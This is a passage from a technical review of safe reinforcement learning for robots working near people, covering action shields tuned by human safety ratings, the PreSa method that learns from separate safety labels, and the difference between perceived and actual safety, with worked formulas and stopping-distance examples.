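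Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints just move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This is a fair objection to writing fifty constraints, but it is much less of a problem for two or three physical limits.

### Shields tuned by people

A *shield* is a program that checks each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) distinguishes *post-shielding*, which blocks an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, from *pre-shielding*, which limits the policy to safe actions before it chooses. If a shield swaps one action for another during training, the learning algorithm should credit the reward to the action the robot took, or the policy will learn to associate the reward with an action the robot didn't take.

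Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shielded system stays safe both during and after training, provided the designer knows the probabilities of the events that matter for safety. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends shields to robots whose positions and movements vary continuously, and its shields change the robot's chosen action as little as possible. In a corridor, though, nobody knows exactly what people will do next. A shield that assumes the worst, such as a person leaping in front of the robot at any moment, might never let the robot pass anyone.

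*Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets people decide how cautious the shield should be. In an inner loop, the robot trains with the shield on. In an outer loop, people say how safe examples of its behavior look, and their answers are used to adjust the shield before the next round of training.

Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a course lecture, explains the adjustment. For a robot among people, the shield has one setting, the minimum distance. The program keeps an estimate μ of the right setting, with uncertainty s. Ratings run from "very unsafe" to "very safe", and the program converts them into suggested settings. If n suggestions have average x and spread v, the new estimate is

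(μ/s² + nx/v²) / (1/s² + n/v²)

Suppose the estimate is 0.5 metres with an uncertainty of 0.2, and four suggestions average 0.9 metres with a spread of 0.4. Both sources count equally, so the new minimum is their average, 0.7 metres. The loop stops when further ratings hardly change the estimate.

The first test used a simulated moon lander, where the shield limited use of the main engine and a program stood in for people. The setting converged to the right value even when half the feedback was random, although it took longer. In two later user studies, a mobile robot navigated around people, and its policies converged to ones that people perceived as safe.

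The method captures far less than a preference reward does, but the designer can read the result, and no other reward can outweigh it. One distance cannot represent much etiquette, and it can make the task impossible, as when two people stand so that no gap in the corridor is wide enough. The robot therefore needs a fallback, such as taking the side passage.

People can also add limits after a robot is in use. Pek describes a simulated delivery robot that got stuck on newly laid carpet. A person without technical training told it never to drive on carpet, and a shield enforced the rule. The robot then always completed the task, while without the shield it never did. Pek warns that mistaken advice can produce fixes that don't work elsewhere.

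### Learning safety from labels

Another approach is to ask people about safety and quality separately. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025), a person compares pairs of recorded segments, chooses the one in each pair that does the task better, and labels each segment safe or unsafe. The method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on these answers without learning a reward.

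It gives each segment a score, which is high if the new policy is more likely than a reference policy to take the recorded actions. If y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the probability that the policy assigns to the label is

p = σ(y × (score − average score))

The program then fits the preferences while requiring p to average at least δ over the recordings. A higher δ makes the policy more cautious.

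PreSa exceeded the safety limit in three of the 17 simulated tasks for which the paper gives detailed results, while a method that first learns separate models of reward and cost exceeded it in 12. PreSa's robots were often worse at the task, so some of the added safety came from giving up performance.

The researchers also used real people's answers for two simulated driving tasks. People then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

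| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate answers on task and safety | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference per pair | 80% | 73% |
| Separate models of reward and cost | 70% | 55% |

The comparison with a single overall preference is the most direct test of whether separate safety labels help. They seem to, but with about 30 drives per task, the difference is roughly five drives out of 60, and 15% of PreSa's drives were still unsafe. Its condition applies to an average over recordings, so it does not stop the robot from taking a dangerous action in a new situation. PreSa might be a good way to teach a robot to act cautiously, but a robot that touches people would still need a force limit in its controller.

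### Feeling safe and being safe

Marta and colleagues' shield and the driving study both depend on what looks safe to people, which is not always safe. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, argue that in a shared workspace the robot must be provably safe and people must feel safe near it. *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* reports that physical safety does not necessarily lead to perceived safety. Tuning the drone's minimum distance and maximum deceleration to people's ratings made the study's 15 participants feel safer.

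The opposite error is more dangerous, because people who get used to a robot may be comfortable with it at a distance from which it could not stop in time. A robot moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and over 1.1 metres from 1.5 metres per second. Even if office workers rate a distance of 0.3 metres as fine, the shield should keep the robot at least its stopping distance away, plus some allowance for its reaction time, and use ratings only to increase that minimum.
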